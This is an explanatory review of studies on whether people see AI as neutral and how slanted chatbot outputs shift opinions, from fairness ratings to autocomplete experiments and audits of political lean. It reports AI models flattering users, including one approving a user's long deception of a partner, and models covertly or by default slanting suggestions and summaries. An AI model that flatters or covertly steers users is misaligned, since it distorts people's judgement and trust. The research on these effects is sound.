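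In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a human or a language model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly less than 75% of the time. They agreed less with justifications they *believed* were AI-written, regardless of who had written them, but they had no overall preference for human-written ones. In particularly hard moral dilemmas, they preferred the AI's justifications.

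The researchers did not assign the beliefs at random, so although this looks like prejudice against AI, readers may instead decide that a machine must have written an argument because they dislike it. Participants did tend to disagree with arguments that weighed costs against benefits. Garcia and colleagues think this may be because people expect machines to reason that way.

### Decisions by managers and machines

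People may judge an AI differently when it makes a decision about them. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, asked 177 students to imagine a dispute with a fellow intern over credit for a project and a job offer. Either a human resources manager or an AI system settled it, and the student either won or lost. Students who lost rated the AI 0.72 points fairer than the manager on a seven-point scale, while those who won rated the two about the same. In a similar experiment with 421 American adults, those who imagined being refused a bonus rated the AI 0.53 points fairer.

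Choi and Chao argue that winners have no reason to question the judge, whereas losers wonder whether someone bore them ill will. This fits another of their experiments, in which 218 students practised clicking on dots and then learned that they had to do five more rounds. Students rated this decision as fairer when it supposedly came from an AI rather than a research assistant. The difference was linked to how unemotional the AI seemed, not how objective it seemed. So when people call an AI fair, they may mean only that it has no personal feelings against them. A hiring system without feelings can still reject more women than men if it has learned from the decisions of managers who did.

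In Choi and Chao's last experiment, all 1,092 participants imagined losing the bonus, and some of those with an AI judge also read a warning that AI can copy the biases of the managers it learns from. They report that people rated the AI as fairer than the manager when there was no warning, but rated the two about the same when there was one.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The paper's statistical coding compares each group with the average of all three groups, not with the manager. The unwarned AI scored 0.14 points above that average and the warned AI 0.01 above it, so the manager must have scored 0.15 below it. This puts the warned AI about 0.16 points above the manager and 0.13 below the unwarned AI. Either difference could be due to chance. The warning may have removed about half of the AI's advantage over the manager or had no effect.

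Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that participants clearly preferred human assessments to algorithmic ones. Participants viewed loan applicants one at a time, each with a prediction of whether the applicant would repay. They thought the predictions came from either a human analyst or a statistical model. For some participants, the predictions were biased against women.

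People rated a model as less accurate and less fair than an analyst who made identical predictions. The gap appeared as soon as they saw one mistake, and it tended to widen when the mistakes were biased. They rated an unbiased model about the same as an analyst who was biased against women.

Mok and colleagues' participants were onlookers who could see the errors, while the people who lost in Choi and Chao's study had no evidence that the decision was wrong. People may give a machine the benefit of the doubt until they see it fail, and then judge it more harshly than they would a person. People who caught Claude giving a wrong answer in the quiz experiment reacted similarly.

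### Asking about AI first or second

The order in which people are asked about AI and human decision-makers can change how biased they think AI is. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries, including Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom. Participants estimated how likely they would be to face discrimination if they applied for a public-sector job, once with an AI system deciding and once with human recruiters deciding, in random order.

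People were more worried about discrimination by human recruiters if they had first thought about AI, and less worried about discrimination by AI if they had first thought about human recruiters.

People may judge AI's neutrality by what they compare it with, which could help explain why surveys and experiments on AI bias seem to disagree. Someone who is asked only "Is AI biased?" may think of news reports about faulty algorithms. If the previous question was about recruiters, the same person may think of a manager who hires his friends and see AI as an improvement. Neither answer is the person's "real" opinion. For a chatbot user, the comparison probably depends on what they would otherwise have read. A chatbot's answer on admission tests may look impartial next to a party leaflet, but might look less so next to a page that sets out both sides.

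### Warnings of political bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested what happens when people learn of a reason to distrust a chatbot. Between December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) about an economic claim that they believed but most academic economists reject. Examples were that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. DiGiuseppe and Robison told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without deceiving anyone.

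Beforehand, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw no message. Another read that AI systems can be biased and are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth read a similar message with details about Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former Speaker of the House.

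| Message before the conversation | Average fall in belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| AI can be biased | About 1.17 | About 2%, easily due to chance |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95% confidence interval for the strongest message runs from 16% to 40%. The figure for the general warning comes from an earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. That warning made almost no difference, perhaps because people couldn't tell from it which way to correct. Readers who learn that a chatbot "may be biased" about admission tests don't know whether to become more or less favourable to the tests unless they also learn that it favours the other party.

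The strongest message, the one about Altman, also made people less likely to change their minds completely. Among those who had firmly believed the claim that most economists think is wrong, 34.4% gave it up entirely when they saw no message, compared with 22.1% when they saw the one about Altman.

In this experiment the chatbot argued for the expert consensus, so distrusting it helped people keep their misconceptions, contrary to the common assumption that more distrust of AI would protect the public. The same message would presumably protect people from a chatbot that argued for a falsehood. The experiment doesn't test whether the message would help people tell a chatbot that is right from one that is wrong, and it's hard to see how it could, because it contained no information about the arguments. By contrast, the money and feedback in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment led people to reject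 more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice.

After the strongest message, people wrote more and argued back more. They did not become noticeably more dismissive, judging by an AI model's comparisons of the transcripts. They were arguing harder for what they already believed, whereas critical thinking requires them to examine their own assumptions as well as the chatbot's. The message also made them somewhat less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20).

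The researchers used only true facts about Altman and real photographs to make the same chatbot look hostile to either party. Both Democrats and Republicans became more likely to say it was biased against them. People's beliefs about a chatbot's politics can therefore change a good deal without any change to the chatbot.

Even after the strongest message, the conversation had almost three-quarters of its usual effect. Each person had only one short conversation, with one model trying to persuade them. Months of hearing politicians call a chatbot biased might weaken the effect further, or people might get used to the accusation and ignore it.

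### An American or a Chinese chatbot

A chatbot's nationality seems to matter less. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced 403 American adults to a chatbot described as either American ("DiscoveryAI") or Chinese ("ZhengheAI"). Both versions were OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against each person's view on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

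Before the conversation, people expected the chatbot labelled "Chinese" to be less honest and caring than the other (d = 0.26), but just as competent. Afterwards, they rated the two as about equally objective. Opinions moved towards the chatbot's side by an average of about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with no clear difference between the labels.

Nationality could still have an effect, because the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest message had an effect of about 0.22, so nationality could matter nearly as much as a partisan warning without the study detecting it. The label also gave people no particular reason to think that the chatbot was biased against them, since a model being Chinese has little to do with whether social media makes people stupid. The result might have been different if they had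 been discussing Taiwan.

In three of the four combinations of label and topic, people who rated the chatbot as more objective moved further towards its side. Like Ballot and colleagues, the researchers asked for these ratings after the conversation, so people may have rated the chatbot as objective because it had convinced them.

### Flattery that passes for fairness

Perceived objectivity might be most misleading when a chatbot agrees with the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too much. Across 11 models, including GPT-4o, the AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

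Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, quotes an example from the study. A user had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and a model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The reply approves of the deception in the tone of a counsellor's report.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. Those who talked to the flattering one felt about one point more strongly, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot more (both its competence and its morals, according to PsyPost) and were keener to use it again. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 version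 of the paper, participants rated the flattering chatbot's replies as 9% better.

It is less certain that users thought the flattery was objective. Schneier reports that participants found the flattering and balanced replies equally "neutral" and couldn't tell them apart, and PsyPost reports that they often called the flattering chatbots fair and honest. Equal ratings show that flattery didn't make a chatbot seem less neutral, but not that it made one seem more neutral. Schneier's claim that participants couldn't tell the replies apart goes too far, since they rated the two kinds differently for quality and trust. In an account from Stanford University (2026), Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says that users know models flatter them. Users may know this about chatbots in general but still think the praise they receive is a fair judgment of their case.

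Another of the experiments, with 801 people, labelled the same replies as coming from either an AI or a human. The label did not detectably affect how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Flattery had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, whichever label they saw. People may give more weight to praise from a source they see as neutral, but those who enjoyed the praise may also have been more inclined to call its source objective.

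Cheng and colleagues also compared a warm, human-like style with a neutral, machine-like one, and the style did not clearly change people's judgements either. So making a flattering chatbot sound more clinical would probably not reduce its influence.

A balanced layout can create a similar problem. PsyPost's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints* describes a chatbot that offered four mainstream headlines on climate change and four alternative ones, some calling it a hoax. Such chatbots tend to earn the trust of people who believe in conspiracy theories. They had some reason to feel that the chatbot treated them fairly, but it did so by giving fringe claims as much space as mainstream ones.

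### When AI seems neutral and when it stops

The label experiments can look contradictory until we compare what each one asked people to judge.

| Experiment | Human alternative | What people judged | Who seemed more neutral or fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Participant, expert or influencer | One message against their view | AI |
| Ballot and colleagues | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | A debate about COVID-19 | Human |
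| Choi and Chao, bad outcome | Manager | A decision about themselves | AI |
| Choi and Chao, good outcome | Manager | A decision about themselves | No clear difference |
| Mok and colleagues | Loan analyst | Predictions with visible errors | Human |

AI tends to seem neutral when people distrust the human alternative, such as a manager who has just ruled against them or an expert on the other side. It only needs to seem less biased than that person. This explains why the AI had no advantage among people who won their dispute, since they had no complaint about the manager.

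Distrust of the human can't explain everything, though. Lu and colleagues' anonymous participant had no more obvious motive than Ballot and colleagues' student, yet people preferred the AI in the first study and the human in the second. People may take a single message for a summary, whereas a chatbot that argues against them for three rounds is clearly meant to persuade. The people in Ballot and colleagues' study also distrusted vaccines and may have seen AI as another official voice. Opinion may also have changed between the two studies, since Lu and colleagues used the names of models that Google has long since replaced. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating one experiment every year with the same text and labels, and by randomly assigning people to either a single message or a debate.

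People see an AI as less neutral when they learn of a specific reason to think it is against them, or when they see it make mistakes. A vague warning has little effect. But a specific reason can be misleading. DiGiuseppe and Robison persuaded people in both parties that the same chatbot was against them. Real mistakes are better evidence, and participants in Mok and colleagues' study noticed bias when they could go through applicants one by one and see which predictions had been wrong. A chatbot user who reads a single answer about admission tests can't make that comparison.

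## Experiments in which the AI's answers are slanted

Slant in an ordinary chatbot's answers is hard to measure, so in most experiments on its effects, researchers slant the answers deliberately. For example, they might ask 300 people to write a short essay on admission tests, randomly assigning 100 to write alone, 100 to use an AI that favours the tests and 100 to use an AI that opposes them. Afterwards, everyone says what they think of the tests, and the AI users also say whether the AI's suggestions were balanced.

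Published results usually include the average change in opinion and the share of people who noticed the slant, but not whether those who noticed it changed their opinions more or less than those who didn't. If average opinion shifts and 70% of people call the AI balanced, most of the people who changed their opinions could still be among the 30% who noticed the slant.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

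Much of this research builds on an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media, with help from GPT-3, in reply to a post on a mock discussion site. Whenever participants paused, the assistant suggested how to continue, and they could press a key to accept its words. The model had a hidden instruction to favour one side. The researchers had to repeat this instruction as people wrote, because otherwise the suggestions tended to follow the opinion of anyone who argued strongly for the other side.

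The assistant changed what people wrote more than what they thought. Compared with writing alone, using the assistant shifted the opinions in people's posts by about half a standard deviation, but their answers to a later survey by only about 0.2 standard deviations. In that survey, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Some participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, since the quickest writers' posts leaned furthest towards the assistant's side. But even among people who spent four to six minutes writing their five sentences, posts shifted by about a third of a standard deviation.

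Few participants said the assistant's suggestions were not "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said so, as did 30% of those who disagreed with it. People may have been more observant than these figures suggest. When the model finished a sentence that the participant had begun, only 62% of its suggestions took the intended side, so some people saw a fairly mixed set. Others may have thought the suggestions one-sided but reasonable, which the question didn't let them say. The experiment also had no balanced assistant for comparison, so we don't know how many people would have called one slanted.

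*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, March 2026) reports two autocomplete experiments with a similar assistant. In the first, as Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words at a time from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without its help.

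On a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 meaning "not sure", people who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The average would shift that much if about half of them moved one full step, say from 3 to 4, and the rest didn't move.

The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant, so new information can't fully explain the shift. Some of the assistant's extra influence may have come from repetition, because people read the list once before they started, whereas the suggestions kept appearing while they decided what to say.

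Seeing the suggestions seems to be enough to have some effect, because opinions also shifted among the about 30% of participants who never accepted one. These participants chose not to accept any, so they may have differed from the rest. However, Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so this group probably started further from the AI's position than average, which would make the shift harder to detect.

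In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance, to compare with their later answers. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking, and the assistant ran on GPT-4. In an example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view," and the AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who had the assistant moved towards its side, while those of people without it did not change.

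About three-quarters of the people given the assistant described its suggestions as "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Most also rejected the idea that it had influenced their thinking.

### Why warnings failed

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others right after. Neither message detectably reduced the shift in their views.

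The experiment could have been too small for the researchers to detect a modest benefit from the warnings. If they divided people evenly among four groups (writing alone, using the assistant without a warning, and using it with each of the two kinds of warning), each group had only about 274 people. But they would probably have detected the effect of a warning that removed most of the shift.

This failure is hard to explain if people changed their views only because they trusted the AI to be neutral, since the warning told them it wasn't. By contrast, DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a chatbot was less persuasive in a debate when users were warned that it opposed their party. People in a debate can see which arguments came from the chatbot and discount them, which is harder after writing with an assistant because its arguments are mixed in with their own.

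Williams-Ceci suggested three possible mechanisms to Dolan. People may change their opinion to match what they wrote, or infer their opinion from it. The AI's arguments may also come to mind more easily when they answer the survey. This last mechanism best fits the people who accepted no suggestions, though the suggestions may still have influenced what they wrote in their own words.

*Reactive Writers* gives another reason a warning might not help. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. A writer who sees six arguments for admission tests might reject four weak ones and keep two good ones. A warning could make the writer stricter about those six but would not supply the arguments against the tests. The study was not designed to establish causes, so this explanation of the shift is plausible but unproven.

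### Slant that nobody asked for

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately used a strong slant to find out what was possible. One possible objection is that ordinary chatbots have no hidden instruction to argue for one side. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this objection by comparing slant they had requested with default slant.

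In one experiment, 1,912 Americans read summaries of two historical events, taken from Wikipedia or written by GPT-4o. One event was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a 1968 campaign in which students demanded courses on the history and culture of people of colour. GPT-4o wrote three versions of the summaries. For the default version, the researchers only told it to act as a historian and teacher, and for the other two they gave it liberal or conservative opinions to write from. All the summaries were factually accurate. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

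| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Effect compared with Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved readers about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones, so a model can influence opinion without anyone asking it to. But the default summaries shifted opinion by only a tenth of a point, while the slanted writing assistant shifted it by almost half a point. The comparison is rough because the topics and tasks were different, but laboratory experiments with a strong slant may well produce larger effects than ordinary answers do.

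The default result is also less secure than the others. Shu and colleagues found no clear effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but an additional analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group, which is hard to reconcile with an overall effect. Wikipedia also isn't a neutral baseline. Readers of GPT-4o's summaries could have ended up more liberal because Wikipedia leaned conservative, or because the two texts differed in clarity or emphasis for reasons unrelated to politics.

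Comparing the liberal and conservative summaries avoids this problem because the same model wrote both. Their readers ended up 0.31 points apart (a d of about 0.4). Neither group read anything false, so fact-checking would not have removed the difference.

The liberal summaries shifted the opinions of readers in every political group, while the conservative ones had a clear effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have conflicted with the model's own lean and produced less persuasive text. They also found that GPT-4o tended to frame other events in a liberal way, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans.

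*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested slant in AI search. Participants read results that either favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and a flattering tone had a smaller, separate effect. People who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic, the idea that machines are more objective than people, were easier to sway. Those who already knew about ranked-choice voting were harder to sway. However, people with more general trust in AI were less affected by the slant, which is a reason to measure trust and perceived objectivity separately.

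### Slant that people can see

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) made the slant much easier to spot. They built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites such as *The Guardian*, the other right-leaning sites such as Fox News, and each had instructions to reflect the matching ideology. Participants saw examples of the sources in advance, and coloured badges marked each citation as left or right. Most participants recognised which way the chatbot leaned.

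The 705 American participants rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, half of them false. They then discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated the headline again. In the first study, people used both chatbots, and in the second they chose one.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first study (five-point scale) | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
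| True, but the chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, and the chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, but the chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline misled people about as much as a right verdict helped them. People were more resistant to wrong verdicts on false headlines, perhaps because some of those headlines already seemed implausible. Everyone used a chatbot, so we can't rule out that people changed some ratings just because the researchers asked twice. But being asked twice wouldn't explain why trust rose after one verdict and fell after another.

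Whether the chatbot shared the participant's politics made little difference. The one clear exception came in the first study, where people gained less trust in a true headline that was awkward for their side if the chatbot also seemed politically distant from them. This suggests that visible slant does not stop people from accepting a verdict. However, both chatbots had to consult fact-checking organisations where possible, and both got most headlines right, so participants had good reason to accept the verdicts. The experiment can't show how they would have reacted to a chatbot that regularly got facts wrong in its own side's favour.

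*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* (2026) reports an experiment on whether a slanted chatbot can harden people's opinions by agreeing with them. The researchers had 1,968 people talk to GPT-4. They told the model to strengthen the person's view on an issue such as housing or immigration, to weaken it, or to talk about something other than politics. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views but showed no sign of increasing it. The effects lasted for up to 21 days, much longer than most of these experiments have tested.

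This is somewhat reassuring about political echo chambers, but people who already feel sure of an opinion can't become much surer. Someone who is 90% confident can rise by only ten points but can fall by 90. In the flattery experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a chatbot made people feel more certain that they had been in the right, but they were describing a personal quarrel, about which they may have had more doubts to begin with.

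A small experiment had results consistent with the one on political confidence. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion during a discussion with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 33% for one that always agreed and 31% for a balanced one. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The result for the balanced chatbot shows that many people change their minds in a discussion even without any slant.

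### When the AI's judgement is biased

Other researchers have studied tasks with right answers, or applicants with equal qualifications, rather than opinions, so they can check whether a biased AI makes people's judgement worse.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue samples. A sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones (or the reverse, for half the participants). The simulated AI classified most samples correctly but always misclassified those in which 60% of the cells were one particular colour. The table shows how often participants misclassified those samples.

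| Experiment | With the AI | Afterwards, without it | People who had never had the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| Experiment 3 | 37% | 33% | 7% |

When they no longer had the AI's advice, people who had used it also tended to extend its mistake to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which it had never advised them. Working without the AI first did not protect people from its mistake. In Experiment 3, the error rate of those who started without it rose from 7% to 37% once they had its advice.

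When asked, 58% of those who had used the AI in Experiment 2 and 81% of participants in Experiment 3 said they had spotted errors in its answers. But spotting an error is easier than seeing that all the errors are of one kind, and people need to see that pattern to know when to ignore the AI's advice.

These participants had learned about the disease minutes earlier from short instructions, and then worked with an AI that was usually right. Some may have concluded that it had information the instructions left out, rather than being careless. A doctor who knows a real disease well might be less ready to drop the rule. The unaided phase came straight after the assisted one, so the experiments show only that the bias lasted for some minutes, although Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term.

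Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that people can gradually pick up a bias from an AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's judgement of the same faces. The AI called about 65% of the sets sad, although only half were. Before seeing any of the AI's judgements, participants called 49.9% of the sets sad. By the last block of trials, they called 61.4% sad, even though they answered before seeing the AI's judgement of each set. People who saw other humans' judgements instead did not become more biased, but those judgements were also much less biased than the AI's.

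In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. They worked with an accurate algorithm, a randomly inaccurate one and a biased one that overstated the figure by about 25 points. The biased algorithm pushed people's own estimates up by about two points, a small fraction of its error, but people underestimated this influence. They said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally. People may recognize an algorithm's influence more readily when it helps them.

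Glickman and Sharot also used a real system, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed White men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at some of the generated images, and chose again. They picked a White man 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% afterwards. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no increase. As in the history experiment, nobody had asked the system for a biased result. The researchers did not test whether the effect lasted.

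### Applicants with German and Turkish names

People do sometimes resist a biased AI. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), 260 German speakers helped choose applicants for two jobs. A simulated hiring algorithm gave each applicant a score out of 100, which participants could change. In one version, equally qualified applicants got nearly the same score. In the other, applicants with Turkish names scored 10% lower than their German counterparts and never reached the final selection.

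Of the 130 people who saw the biased scores, 54 (about 42%) said the algorithm favoured Germans. Fifteen of the 130 who saw the fair scores (about 12%) said the same, so some people evidently suspect this kind of bias even when it isn't there. If the same share of the first group would have said so anyway, the biased scores led only about a third of the others to report bias.

Participants nevertheless corrected part of the bias. Compared with people who saw fair scores, they tended to raise Turkish applicants' scores and lower those of the matching Germans. On average across the four matched pairs, these changes narrowed the gap by about four points. The algorithm had created a gap of at most ten points. Participants varied greatly, and some widened the gap.

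Those who changed the scores most were no more likely to say that the algorithm was biased. They may have seen that individual scores did not match the qualifications without noticing that those applicants had Turkish names. They did better than the participants in the tissue experiments, possibly because they could compare two similar CVs side by side and already had some idea of what makes a good manager. People with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were somewhat less likely to report the bias, so the people whose oversight matters most may be the least likely to report such bias.

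### How far people moved and whether they noticed

| Experiment | AI | Effect | Who noticed | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | GPT-3 | About 0.2 standard deviations | 10% if it agreed with them, 30% if not | Same session |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Almost 0.5 points out of 5 | About a quarter at most | Same session |
| Shu and colleagues, default | GPT-4o | 0.1 points out of 5 | Not reported | Same session |
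| He and colleagues, wrong verdicts | GPT-5.1 | 0.3 to 1 point out of 5 | Most saw the political lean | Same session |
| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | GPT-4 | Lower confidence | Not reported | Up to 21 days |
| Vicente and Matute | Simulated | 18–33% errors after the AI had gone, compared with 5–7% | 58–81% saw errors | Same session |
| Glickman and Sharot, faces | Purpose-built | "Sad" answers rose from 50% to 61% | Not reported | Same session |
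| Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach | Simulated | People corrected part of the bias | 42%, but 12% with fair scores | Same session |

People often fail to notice slant, and may still be influenced by it when they do. Most participants in the fact-checking study could see the chatbot's politics, and most people in the third tissue experiment knew the AI made errors, yet both groups followed the AI's answers. In the hiring study, people who reported seeing no bias sometimes corrected it anyway. So the share of people who call an AI balanced is a poor measure of how many it has misled.

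People are also more likely to notice a slant when the AI openly takes a side. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used chatbots that openly agreed or disagreed with people, and most participants could tell which theirs had done. They recognised disagreement less often than agreement, possibly because the chatbots disagreed so politely. A writing assistant doesn't address the user, which may be why so few people noticed its slant.

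Researchers could better measure whether people notice slant by repeating the hiring study and giving some participants a balanced AI. Suppose 25% of people call the slanted assistant unbalanced. If 20% say the same of the balanced one, most of the apparent detection would be general suspicion. If only 2% do, most of the 25% would have noticed a real slant.

### Voters and long-term users

We can't tell from these experiments how many votes a slanted chatbot would change. Most dealt with topics on which people may not have had firm opinions, and opinions about candidates seem harder to move. In an experiment described in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), a chatbot built to favour Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The half-point shift in the autocomplete experiments would be about 12 points on such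 a scale, although that assistant never openly tried to persuade anyone.

Payment also changes what people do. Participants had to write about the death penalty or read about a strike to earn their money, whereas most people never ask a chatbot about either. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will keep seeing little political news however good AI becomes, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. Paid participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. This probably wasn't a big problem for Jakesch and colleagues, since only about 14% of their participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

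Outside the laboratory, people can choose their chatbot. When He and colleagues let participants choose, 89% of liberals took the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives took the right-leaning one. If people mostly choose AI that agrees with them, there will be fewer opinions for it to reverse, and experiments that assign the slant at random will overestimate how much AI shifts opinions outside the laboratory. But people who use a chatbot mainly for email or homework may never think about its politics when choosing one.

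Small effects could still matter in a close election. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania might be enough to change the result. That is realistic, as Donald Trump won the state by about 44,000 votes in 2016 and would have lost it if just over 22,000 of his voters had switched to Hillary Clinton.

However, a chatbot could have that effect only if its slant favoured the same candidate for most users, reached undecided people, and lasted until they voted.

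We also don't know how the effect changes over months of use. It might grow with repeated exposure, as it did over a few hundred trials in the experiment with faces. It might also level off once people have heard the AI's arguments, or fade as they hear different ones from friends, newspapers and other chatbots.

A direct test would give thousands of people a slanted assistant for a year and follow their opinions and votes. This would be hard to justify ethically, because the researchers might influence a real election. Telling participants about the slant afterward might not undo the harm, since it did not reverse the shift in the autocomplete experiment. A more acceptable design would randomly give people free access to one of several commercial chatbots that already lean in different directions, and compare the groups' opinions over time.

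## Audits of slant in the chatbots people use

In most experiments on slant, the researchers decided which way the AI would lean. Audits measure how far ordinary chatbots lean, and in which direction, by scoring repeated answers to the same questions with a set rule or a panel of judges. They show what slant users are exposed to but don't measure how it affects them.

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 20 times whether universities should require admission tests, and scores each answer from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour). The average is −0.6 and the standard deviation is 1. The auditor could learn little from a single answer, because scores of −1.6 and +0.4 would both be common. With 20 answers, the average has a margin of error of just under 0.5, so the lean against tests is unlikely to be due to chance.

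The result also depends on which answers the auditor scores as zero, meaning no slant. One auditor might give a zero to answers that spend equal space on both sides, and another to answers that match expert opinion. They could score the same 20 answers differently without either making a mistake.

### Questionnaires, users' ratings and open answers

The simplest way to audit a chatbot for slant is to give it a political quiz written for people, with statements to agree or disagree with. A neutral score is the middle of the quiz's scale, which depends on the statements its writers picked. Rozado (2025) notes in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that forcing a model to choose from fixed options is unlike ordinary use. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* that models also tend to prefer options in certain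 positions on a list. A chatbot might therefore agree with a statement supporting admission tests partly because of where "agree" appeared among the options.

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring several political dimensions, since a single left–right score can hide differences between them. When they asked models to classify news articles, the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Many audits use AI models as judges, and a judge with the same tendency would find left-wing slant in balanced answers.

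The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked users to judge whether chatbot answers were slanted. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, making 180,126 evaluations. Under this method, an answer counts as neutral if users don't see it as favouring either side.

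*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that users saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of slant, since Republicans might call an answer left-wing just because they disagree with it. In one example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba produced an answer in favor of abolishing the US death penalty that didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime.

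Users can still be wrong about what is balanced. They can't notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it, and they may mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. Hall acknowledges this problem and calls neutrality "not a panacea". The raters were also all American, and the answer on the death penalty would probably seem less partisan in Germany, where executions have little support among the main parties.

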